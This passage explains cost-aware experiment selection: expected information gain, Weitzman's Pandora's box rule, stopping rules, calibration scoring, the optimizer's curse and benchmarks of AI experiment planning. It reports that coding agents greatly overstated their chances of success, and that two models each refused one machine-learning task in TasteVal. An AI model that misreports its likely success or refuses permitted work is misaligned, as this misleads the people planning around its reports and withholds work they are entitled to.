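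The calculation grows very quickly with each experiment added to the plan. With 50 candidates and two outcomes each, there are 940,800 possible paths through three experiments and about 8 billion through five. A well-designed program can skip many of them, but finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues point out in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics* that particular cases may still be easy, and they argue for balancing spending on computation against spending in the laboratory.

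### The 2004 robot scientist

Bryant and colleagues were working on the project that produced the yeast robot Adam, and they replaced the rest of the tree with an estimate:

expected cost ≈ cost of this trial + average cost of the other trials × number of trials still needed

A good yes-or-no trial removes about one bit of entropy, so the number of trials still needed after the next one is roughly the entropy of the hypotheses that would remain, averaged over that trial's possible results.

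King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, tested this rule on real yeast. The robot had to rediscover which genes produce which enzymes in the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. A strain that lacks one of these genes may not grow without an added nutrient that makes up for the missing enzyme. Each experiment therefore tested whether a strain grew when given one or two nutrients.

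Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a design with eight strains and nine nutrients, giving 45 combinations for each strain and 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds would be enough for most of the strains, so the team stopped after five rounds, which took about ten days. The relative costs of the nutrients ranged from 10 to 9,375.

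The team compared the expected-cost rule with always choosing the cheapest remaining experiment and with choosing at random. The accuracies below come from the popular science site Hayadan, and the costs from King and colleagues.

| Strategy | Accuracy reached | Cost relative to the expected-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost rule | 79.5% | 1 |
| Cheapest first | 73.9% | About 3 |
| Random | 57.4% | About 100 |

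A single nutrient, phosphoenol pyruvate, accounts for much of the factor of 100. It costs 9,375 and appears in nine of the 45 combinations, and leaving it out would make the average random experiment about eight times cheaper. The comparison with cheapest-first is more informative. Cheap experiments save little if they don't separate the hypotheses, and Hayadan reports that the expected-cost rule reached 70% accuracy with half as many experiments as cheapest-first.

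The team also compared the robot with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage quoted in Craven's lecture slides, *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (2009), they report no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. With only nine people, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Conditions were also close to ideal for the robot, because biologists already knew the pathway and had given the robot a detailed logical model for predicting outcomes.

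### How far ahead to plan

Newer planners keep more of the tree but limit its depth. Guo and colleagues' planner, COPEx, simulates a few possible results for each of the next few experiments and searches for the best plan. The laboratory runs only the first experiment, and COPEx then plans again using the real result. Two neural networks, trained beforehand, make this fast enough to use. One estimates the posterior after each simulated result, and the other supplies starting designs for the search.

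In one simulated test, the experimenter learns a person's preferences by asking them to rate the difference between two baskets of goods. Large changes from one question to the next would confuse people, so each unit of change uses up part of a fixed budget. The table shows the average information gained over 100 runs, with an uncertainty of 0.4 to 0.6.

| Look-ahead | Information, budget of 100 | Information, budget of 150 | Computing time |
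|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 seconds |
| One further experiment | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 seconds |
| Three further experiments | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 seconds |

Planning one experiment ahead with a budget of 100 yielded more information than not planning with a budget of 150. Planning three ahead did worse than planning one ahead. Guo and colleagues suggest this may be because errors in the estimated posteriors build up over longer plans, although the difference is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

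Planning ahead helped most when the budget was nearly gone. In tests on learning a mathematical function, looking three experiments ahead worked better than not looking ahead when the budget covered about 10 experiments. When it covered about 20, looking ahead made little difference, because the limit affected only the last few choices. Looking one or two experiments ahead therefore seems a sensible default, and is most likely to help towards the end of a grant.

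### Choosing pilot runs for large AI models

Developers of language models face an expensive version of the same choice. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. To fit a law, they train many small models, and this alone can cost millions of dollars. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, wanted to know which of these pilot runs are worth paying for. Their method, SL², scores each run by

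(expected drop in uncertainty about the large models) / cost^0.4

An exponent of 1 would give the ordinary ratio of benefit to cost, and 0 would ignore cost. At 0.4, a run that costs 100 times as much needs about 6 times the benefit to score equally well. The company's knockout would score higher than its assay with any exponent below 0.6, so the choice of exponent matters as much as the choice of λ did earlier.

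They tested the method on 65 scaling laws in eight tasks. For six tasks, the largest budget was 10% of the cost of running every pilot. For the other two, where costs were more uniform, it was 50%. The table shows how well the fitted laws predicted the large models at these budgets, averaged over the tasks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| How the pilot runs were chosen | Average R² |
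|---|---|
| SL² | 0.79 |
| Largest drop in prediction error, using one best fit | 0.77 |
| D-optimality | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | 0.29 |
| Every available run | 0.71 |

Choosing the cheapest runs first performed worst, because results from the smallest models are little help in predicting those of the largest. Using every run also did worse than using a well-chosen fraction. Scaling laws are only approximate, so many small runs can make the fit less accurate at the sizes that matter.

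The second method in the table scores runs much as SL² does, but it uses a single fitted law, while SL² keeps several plausible ones. It came within 0.02 of SL², so most of the benefit probably comes from specifying what to predict and accounting for cost. Both methods choose one run at a time, and Li and colleagues name planning over several runs as a next step.

### Pandora's box

In one common situation, a simple rule gives the best possible plan without searching a tree. The economist Martin Weitzman found the rule in 1979, and Xie and colleagues build on it. In Weitzman's problem, you face several closed boxes, each of which costs c to open and holds a prize of unknown value X. You can open them in any order and stop whenever you like, but you keep only the best prize. A chemist testing catalysts is in much the same position, since she will use only the best one.

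Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, z, which solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

If you already had a prize worth z, the average gain from opening the box would equal the cost of opening it. The best plan is to open the boxes in order from highest z to lowest, and to stop once your best prize is worth at least as much as the highest z among the unopened boxes.

Suppose two boxes each cost 5 to open. One has a 20% chance of holding 100, and the other has a 90% chance of holding 50. Otherwise, they are empty.

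Long shot: 0.2 × (100 − z) = 5, so z = 75

Safer box: 0.9 × (50 − z) = 5, so z ≈ 44.4

The long shot should come first, even though its average prize is only 20, compared with 45 for the safer box. If it holds 100, you stop. If it's empty, you open the safer box. On average this yields

−5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 50 − 5) = 47

If you open the safer box first and find 50, it is still worth trying the long shot, because 50 is less than 75. So you always pay for both boxes, and the average is 46. The prize is the same in either order, but starting with the long shot gives you a 20% chance of not paying for the second box.

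Ranking the boxes by either the ratio or net value would put the safer box first. Both measures undervalue the long shot because they leave out the option of opening the safer box if the long shot turns out to be empty.

The rule is guaranteed to be best only if the boxes are independent and opening one reveals its prize exactly. It doesn't apply to the company's assay and knockout, because both test the same hypothesis and a result from one changes the forecast for the other.

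### When to stop

Under Weitzman's plan, we stop when no remaining experiment has an expected improvement greater than its cost. If y is the best result so far, the expected improvement from another experiment is E[max(X − y, 0)]. This falls as y rises and equals the cost c exactly when y = z, so y is at least z whenever the expected improvement is no more than c.

Xie and colleagues apply this rule to Bayesian optimization, where a result at one setting also changes the forecasts for others, so they recalculate every expected improvement after each result. In the earlier yield example, the best next run was at 32°C, with an expected improvement of 0.92 points. If that run costs $500, it is worth doing only when a point of yield is worth more than about $543. The laboratory has to set the value of a point before it starts, since someone who sets it later can justify stopping at any time.

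Xie and colleagues prove that, when the model is right, a laboratory that follows the stopping rule does at least as well on average as one that stops after its first run, counting both the cost of the runs and the shortfall from the best possible result. The guarantee requires one of two matching methods for choosing the next run, one based on Weitzman's z and the other on expected improvement divided by cost. The authors found that many other combinations of selection and stopping rules didn't meet even this guarantee in practice.

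In simulations with eight adjustable variables and a correct model, the rule did nearly as well as stopping at the best moment chosen with hindsight. Results on real machine-learning problems were more mixed. On LCBench, which contains records of training neural networks on 35 datasets, it ranked among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the cost of computing and the selection method, compared with 15 expected by chance. On NATS-Bench, where the task is to find the best of 32,768 network designs, simpler rules, including one that stops after five runs without improvement, did better on two of the three datasets.

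The statistical model is unreliable when it has little data, so early signals to stop are often false alarms. Xie and colleagues ignored them for the first 20 runs. A laboratory that can run only a dozen experiments can't do this, and should rely more on a scientist's judgement of whether the model is ready.

Looking at one experiment at a time can also end a project too soon. Suppose the company's assay has come out positive, raising the probability of its hypothesis to 0.70, and the knockout is unavailable. A second assay by itself would not change the company's decision to launch, because a negative result would only lower the probability to 0.50, which is still above the break-even point of 0.40. But two negatives in a row would lower it to 0.30 and stop the launch. The company could run a second assay and pay for a third only if the second is negative. That plan costs $1,420 on average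 and is worth $2,100.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) gives a safer test. If the cheapest useful experiment costs more than the EVPI, no series of experiments can be worthwhile. After a positive knockout, the probability of the hypothesis is 0.95 and the EVPI is 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000, so a second knockout at $8,000 isn't worth running. The EVPI doesn't rule out more assays at $1,000 each, but it would take four negatives in a row to stop the launch. The chance of that is about 2%, so the company should launch now.

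The EVPI can greatly overstate the value of further experiments when the remaining budget is too small to get close to certainty. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, calculates a tighter upper bound on what the remaining trials could add when a laboratory has a fixed number of them to spread over independent options before choosing one. If the bound is too small to matter to the laboratory, it can stop and know roughly how much it might be giving up. Guha also gives an efficient way to allocate the trials that always achieves at least 43% of the best possible value and may do much better on an ordinary problem.

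### Running experiments in parallel

Everything so far assumes that each result arrives before the next choice. Laboratories often run experiments in parallel, which saves time but means choosing some of them without knowing how the others turned out.

With the two boxes, opening both at once yields 46 on average, compared with 47 for opening the long shot first and then deciding whether to open the other. But the one-at-a-time plan needs a second round 80% of the time, so opening both together is better if waiting for that round lowers the payoff by more than 1.25. When experiments are cheap and slow, as in growing yeast overnight, running them in parallel will often be better.

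A program should fill a batch by adding experiments one at a time, scoring each by how much it would add to those already in the batch, averaged over their possible results. If it just took the experiments with the highest individual scores, they might all answer the same question. Once the knockout is in the company's batch, the assay adds nothing to the launch decision, so the space should go to an experiment for another programme.

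King describes BATCHIE, a system that chooses experiments for screening drug combinations. It aims to learn how cells respond across all the combinations instead of finding only the best one. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after running about 4% of the possible experiments.

Working in parallel loses little when the experiments concern separate questions. Aberystwyth University explains that the 2004 robot could prepare experiments on four genes while those on the other four were incubating. Each gene had its own set of hypotheses, so the robot had little to gain by waiting for results from the other four.

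Running experiments together also changes their costs. If $6,000 of the knockout's $8,000 pays for preparing the cells, a second knockout in the same batch might cost only $2,000, so an experiment that isn't worth running by itself may be worth adding. But one contaminated bottle of growth medium can ruin the whole batch. A laboratory that wants to repeat an important experiment should therefore put the repeat in a different batch, even if that means paying for the preparation twice.

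## Checking the estimates behind the ranking

The company ranks the knockout (candidate B) first because it believes the experiment gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the true figure were only 80%, the knockout's expected value of sample information (EVSI) would fall from $17,500 to $10,000. After paying $8,000 for the experiment, the company would expect to gain $2,000, half the expected gain from the quick assay (A). The company can find such a mistake only by comparing its forecasts with results, because the formulas produce a value whether or not the probabilities are right.

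### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to true hypotheses than to false ones. A forecaster can do either without the other. If half the hypotheses in a set are true, a forecaster that gives 0.5 to all of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones. A forecaster that gives 0.11 to every true hypothesis and 0.10 to every false one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

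The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the system assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. The order is enough to pick the most likely hypothesis, but expected information gain (EIG) and EVSI also depend on how large the probabilities are.

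The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and lower is better. For forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, where only the first hypothesis is true,

Brier score = [(0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.18

Forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster who used only 0.10 and 0.11 would score 0.40, despite the perfect ordering.

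The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If someone believes a hypothesis has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 for a report of 1. A laboratory that trains or pays forecasters by the plain gap instead of its square teaches them to overstate their confidence, because the honest report then averages 0.42, which is worse than the 0.30 for a report of 1.

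### The Edison Scientific study

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, an October 2026 study from the company Edison Scientific, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) assembled 96,000 biological hypotheses that real studies had already tested, plus 6,000 more for the main test. They came in equal numbers from three domains:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells
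- whether a line of cancer cells depends on a certain gene
- whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction

For each hypothesis, a model saw up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, but never the decisive result. It then gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. By design, half of the hypotheses were true.

The team tested two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as they stood in July 2026. It also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the 96,000 hypotheses to make Ibis0. Two versions of Ibis0 write out a probability and were rewarded in training with one minus the squared error. A third, the classifier, produces a number directly and was trained with a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. The last column of the table shows the Brier score after a simple correction described below.

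| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, untrained, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

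Both frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but on average they scored worse than a forecaster who always answered 0.5. Claude Opus 5 did beat that forecaster on genetic variants, with a score of 0.202.

The models' main error was giving probabilities that were too low, and the design of the test may explain much of this. In nature, only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene dependencies would count as true. A model that gives a hypothesis a 10% probability when the background rate is 9% is rating it slightly more likely than average. In a test set where half the hypotheses are true, the same evidence would justify about 53%. Telling the models to start from a probability of 0.5 helped modestly, but it made their ordering of the hypotheses worse.

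Rescaling helped much more. It fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and their outcomes, and then corrects new forecasts by

log-odds after = a × log-odds before + b

This is called Platt scaling. It hardly changes the order of the forecasts, but it brought Claude Opus 5 from 0.277 to 0.200, close to the trained models. So the frontier models had much of the relevant knowledge but expressed it on the wrong scale. To rescale forecasts this way, a laboratory must have kept a record of past forecasts with known outcomes in the same domain.

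When the team left one domain out of training, the classifier kept 58–86% of its improvement in calibration on that domain but essentially none of its improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in each of the three domains were true. A laboratory starting on a new kind of assay should therefore check the classifier's estimates again.

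### Updates that are too large

Igoe and colleagues also showed the models the evidence one result at a time and compared each change in the odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarized the comparison as a slope, where 1 means that the updates were the right size and a value below 1 means that they were too large.

Every model's slope was below 1, ranging from 0.13 for untrained Qwen3 without reasoning to 0.89 for Ibis0 without reasoning, with the frontier models in between. At 0.13, a result that led the model to multiply the odds by 10 justified multiplying them by only about 1.3. Random variation in the written answers makes the updates look somewhat more excessive than they are. But the classifier has no such variation, and its slope was only 0.41 despite having the best Brier score. A model can therefore score well overall and still make updates that are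 much too large.

This matters for choosing experiments because EIG is a forecast of how far beliefs will move. If a program with a slope of 0.41 scored the company's candidates, it would put the quick assay at 0.49 bits instead of 0.12, and the knockout at 0.99 instead of 0.71. The knockout would still come first, but it would look only twice as informative as the assay instead of six times. Overreaction inflates the estimates for weak experiments most, so a program that also weighs cost would choose too many of them.

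### Does calibration lead to better choices?

The study then tested how systems choose experiments. For each of 512 hypotheses per domain, a system received 16 candidate experiments with their results hidden and picked one result to reveal. Some systems asked a language model for the most informative candidate. Others calculated EIG from Ibis0's probabilities, using outcomes either simulated by a second trained model or drawn from the training data.

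| How the system chose | Information from the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Highest EIG, simulated outcomes | 0.155 bits |
| Highest EIG, outcomes from the training data | 0.131 bits |
| Asking a language model, best case | 0.062 bits |
| At random | 0.023 bits |

When the team asked models directly to choose an experiment, Ibis0 chose no better than the others. Its calibrated probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate EIG explicitly. Anyone who has calibrated a model should therefore get probabilities from it and use a formula to choose the experiment.

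The size of the advantage is less certain. The team measured information with the Ibis0 classifier, which the EIG method also used to choose experiments, so the measurement was not fully independent of the method. The classifier's estimates also shift too much in response to results, which inflates the number of bits. To reach a given probability on the right answer, the EIG method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice, but it was only slightly ahead of asking Claude Opus 5. For drug effects, the best EIG and frontier methods were statistically tied on information.

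All the experiments also had the same assumed cost, so the test gives no evidence about choices like the company's, where one candidate costs eight times as much as another.

### Agents' confidence in their own work

A ranking also requires an estimate of the chance that an experiment or analysis will work at all, which often comes from the agent that would carry it out. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success on each task before the work began, after reading the finished solution, or after being told to search it for bugs.

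| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A laboratory that budgeted using Gemini's 77% estimate would plan for 1.3 attempts per task but need about 4.5.

Reading the solution didn't help the models judge it. All three distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Forecasts usually fell during the work, but they fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed.

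The bug search improved calibration the most, but cost about twice as much as an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it only lowered every forecast by about the same amount, and rescaling the forecasts using past results would have worked far better. But because this model's forecasts barely distinguished its successes from its failures, the rescaled forecasts would mostly be near 35%, which is fine for planning a budget but little use for choosing between tasks.

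Asking several models for an estimate is a poor substitute for checking it. Before the work began, three models predicted whether each task would succeed. All three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These were programming tasks with clear tests, and laboratory work may differ. But other studies found similar results. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents running GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks. On a set of airline tasks in *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), agents' stated confidence predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.485.

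The models in the Edison Scientific study instead gave hypotheses too little probability. A correction learned from one kind of question can therefore make estimates for another kind less accurate. For this reason, a laboratory needs separate records for hypotheses, outcomes and chances of success.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates that are right on average still mislead anyone who picks the highest one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose 20 experiments are each worth exactly $10,000, and a program's estimates err by $3,000 (one standard deviation) in either direction. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the top experiment will look worth about

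$10,000 + 1.87 × $3,000 ≈ $15,600

If each experiment costs $12,000, the program will report an expected profit of $3,600, and the laboratory will lose $2,000.

The winner's curse gets worse as the list gets longer. With 50 candidates, the top one would look worth about $16,700, and with 1,000, about $19,700, though none is worth more than $10,000. A language model that proposes more experiments therefore makes the top one look better, even if the experiments themselves are no better.

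Real differences between the options reduce the effect, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, they originally gave the average disappointment as 0.22 standard errors, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007.

Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, then

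corrected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value of experiments of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The fraction is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences. In the example above, τ is zero, so every estimate shrinks to $10,000. If τ were also $3,000, the top estimate would average about $17,900 and shrink to about $14,000, which would be the average true value of the experiment ranked first.

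When every estimate is equally uncertain, shrinking them leaves the order unchanged and affects only whether the top-ranked experiment is worth running. The order can change when some estimates are less certain than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins, and they range from 36 to 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice even though another is labelled 60.

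The formula gets this right using only the labels and the known size of the errors. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The errors have a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences. The fraction is 5 / 71.5 = 0.07, so the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the exact 50.

Other readers of the essay rightly objected that the correction is only as good as its prior. But hierarchical models can learn the prior from a whole group of estimates, much as the box calculation does. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used such models. σ is harder to find. Asking a language model for the same estimate ten times shows how much its answers vary, but misses any error that all ten share.

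### When the model is wrong

Shrinkage assumes that the errors are random. Misspecification, in which none of the model's hypotheses or outcome forecasts matches reality, is a deeper problem. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that a system that chooses its own data relies on the model twice, to choose experiments and to interpret the results. Misspecification therefore does more damage in such a system.

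Suppose a drug's true effect at dose x is 1 + 2x − 0.5x², for doses from 0 to 4. The effect rises from 1 at dose 0 to 3 at dose 2, then falls back to 1 at dose 4. A program models the effect as a straight line. A straight line is best estimated from measurements at its two ends, so the program takes ten measurements at dose 0 and ten at dose 4. Both sets average about 1, so the fitted line is nearly flat and the program reports that the dose makes no difference.

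If single measurements vary by 0.3, the program will predict an effect of 1 at the middle dose, with a standard error of only 0.07, when the true effect is 3. More data at the ends would shrink the standard error without correcting the prediction. Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because the line fits all the data collected. Measurements spread evenly over the doses would still give a flat line, but at about 2.3, and its average squared error would be a sixth as large. Anyone who plotted those measurements would also easily see the curve.

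Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) measured this kind of harm in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. In one simulation, a program had to locate the sources of a signal by choosing points at which to measure the signal's strength. When the program's model was wrong, choosing points by EIG made its prediction error rise slightly as it collected more data. The study did not measure the program's stated confidence, but a program that applies Bayes' theorem usually becomes more certain with more data, so its confidence would tend to rise along with its error.

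Their own method favours experiments that resemble the cases where predictions will matter, and ones likely to offset the model's error. It had the lowest error in all three simulations, but in two of them its data were less representative than any other method's, so representative data can't fully explain the low error.

### A robust method and its price

Barlas and colleagues' remedy is to trust surprising measurements less, both when updating beliefs and when choosing the next experiment. In its most successful version, the weight of a result y depends on how far it falls from the expected value γ:

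weight = ω / √(1 + (y − γ)² / c²)

The scientist sets ω, which controls how fast the program learns, and the scale c. When ω is 1, a result that matches the expected value has a weight of 1, a result c away from it has a weight of 0.71, and a result 3c away has a weight of 0.32.

In a similar search for two hidden objects, with some measurements corrupted, ordinary EIG searched the wrong places and failed to find both, while the robust method found them. But in a simulated drug study with only five experiments, the robust method learned more slowly than ordinary EIG when the model was right. A higher ω would have narrowed that gap but given less protection. The scientist has to choose ω before seeing any data.

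The method protects against bad measurements and wrong assumptions about noise, but the simulations didn't test what happens when the hypotheses themselves are wrong. In that case, a surprising result may be the most valuable one in the study. Yet in the dose example, a measurement of 3 at the middle dose would get a low weight because the straight line predicts 1. The method therefore suits a laboratory with unreliable instruments and well-understood science better than one exploring something new.

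Two simpler precautions are to assume more noise and to plan for the worst case. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that models with more assumed noise are less affected by the bias that comes from choosing their own data. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) ranks experiments by the lowest EIG they could have after a small change to the prior. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also uses the worst case, within a limit on how wrong the model can be.

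The company can run a similar check by hand. If both tests were 10 percentage points less accurate than it believes, the knockout would still have a net value of $4,500, while the assay would be worthless and the company would lose the $1,000 it cost. The knockout would therefore still be the company's first choice with that error, but not with the larger one at the start of this section.

### Checks a laboratory can run

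None of these methods can add a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, but a few practices can show that something is wrong and suggest what it is.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Score the logged forecasts | A worse score than always forecasting the usual success rate | Poor calibration, or no real knowledge of the question |
| Compare chosen experiments with randomly chosen ones | Only the chosen ones fall short of their estimates | The optimizer's curse |
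| The same comparison | Surprises are more common among the random ones | A model that is wrong in places the system avoids |
| Repeat a surprising result | The surprise disappears | A mistake in the laboratory, or chance |
| Repeat a surprising result | The surprise comes back | A missing hypothesis or a bad outcome forecast |

Before an experiment starts, the system should log its forecasts in a file that it can't edit afterwards. The log should include the probability of every possible result, the estimated cost, the chance that the run will fail, and the chance that the result will change the decision. Nobody can observe the true EVSI, but comparing that last forecast with how often decisions actually change gives a practical check on it. For example, the company expects a 50% chance that the knockout will stop the launch. If experiments with that forecast change only one decision in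 five, the system is overestimating their value.

**Scoring.** Even a small log is enough to detect large errors. If a system correctly gives each of 20 independent events an 80% chance, about 16 should happen, and the chance of 12 or fewer is only 3%. Twenty forecasts are therefore easily enough to detect overconfidence like that of the programming agents, but too few to reliably distinguish a true rate of 80% from one of 70%. The laboratory should compare Brier scores only on the same set of questions, because easier questions produce better scores.

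**Random experiments.** A laboratory should perhaps pick one experiment in ten at random from the safe and affordable candidates. In the Edison Scientific test, replacing one first choice in ten with a random one would have lost about 9% of the information. In return, the laboratory gets results from experiments that the system didn't choose. A single random measurement near the middle dose would have shown that the straight line was wrong. When experiments are very expensive, a laboratory may prefer to pick at random from the cheaper candidates, which still tests part of the model.

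**Repeats.** Suppose a result had a forecast probability of 1%, and 5% of runs contain an unnoticed mistake that would produce that result half the time. If the model is right, the chance that a mistake caused the result is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

A repeat with fresh materials is therefore worth running before anyone revises the theory. It also gives a fairer estimate of the effect's size. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) explains that measured effects are biased when people select experiments for their results. This is the optimizer's curse applied to results instead of forecasts. The laboratory should repeat a few unsurprising results too. If it rechecks only the results that contradict the model, mistakes that agree with the model will stay in the record and make the model look better than it is.

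## How well current AI systems choose experiments

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how well AI systems choose experiments, nearly all of them in AI research, where an experiment is a program that a computer can run in minutes or hours. Their results look contradictory, because the best model beat human experts at planning experiments on a fixed problem, while most models did no better than chance at picking the research proposals that experts prefer.

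### Improving a score on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model plans a series of experiments on a problem that someone else has chosen. Its eight machine-learning tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent implemented and ran it, and the model read the report and decided what to try next. Every model used the same coding agent, so the models' own programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. The model could see its validation score throughout, but its final score came from hidden test data.

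Twenty-four experts attempted the same tasks with the same coding agent and budget. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its expert baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this skill experimental research taste, and they measure it by how much computing it saves:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score

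The expert and the model rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. If the expert ends with the lower score after 40 hours, and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends with the lower score after 40 hours, and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The average over runs and tasks is a geometric mean, so 4 and 0.25 average to 1. A model much weaker or stronger than the experts is compared with another model closer to its own level, and the ratios are multiplied together.

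| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused one task, so their figures cover the other seven. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it sets the average of a model's six runs against the best human attempt, but it also disadvantages the experts, who could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

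The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final result, measured as a fraction of the expert's improvement over a naive solution, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Progress slows within a run, which may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that ends at 90% has a multiplier of 20/40 = 0.5, while one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1. The second model's result is 11% better, but its multiplier is twice as high. The three-month doubling is therefore a good measure of how quickly models are saving computing time on these tasks, but a poor measure of how quickly their results are improving.

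The visible score also seems to have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the validation data and the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison still had the score. Even so, a drop of about half suggests that the models may do worse in fields where nobody can score an idea in ten minutes.

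In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The transcripts show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for telling a real improvement from luck.

The models beat the experts on these tasks by choosing well what to combine and test, not by inventing new methods. A language model with web access sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either, about 72% of which combined existing components.

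### Ranking candidates before running them

TasteVal scores a series of decisions together. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) isolated one decision, which candidate to run next. They used AIRA-dojo, an agent that improves machine-learning code step by step. At each step, it normally takes the best-scoring solution so far, writes a changed version and runs it. They had it write 15 versions instead of one and added a preference model, a language model that compares the versions two at a time in a knockout tournament. The agent then ran only the winner.

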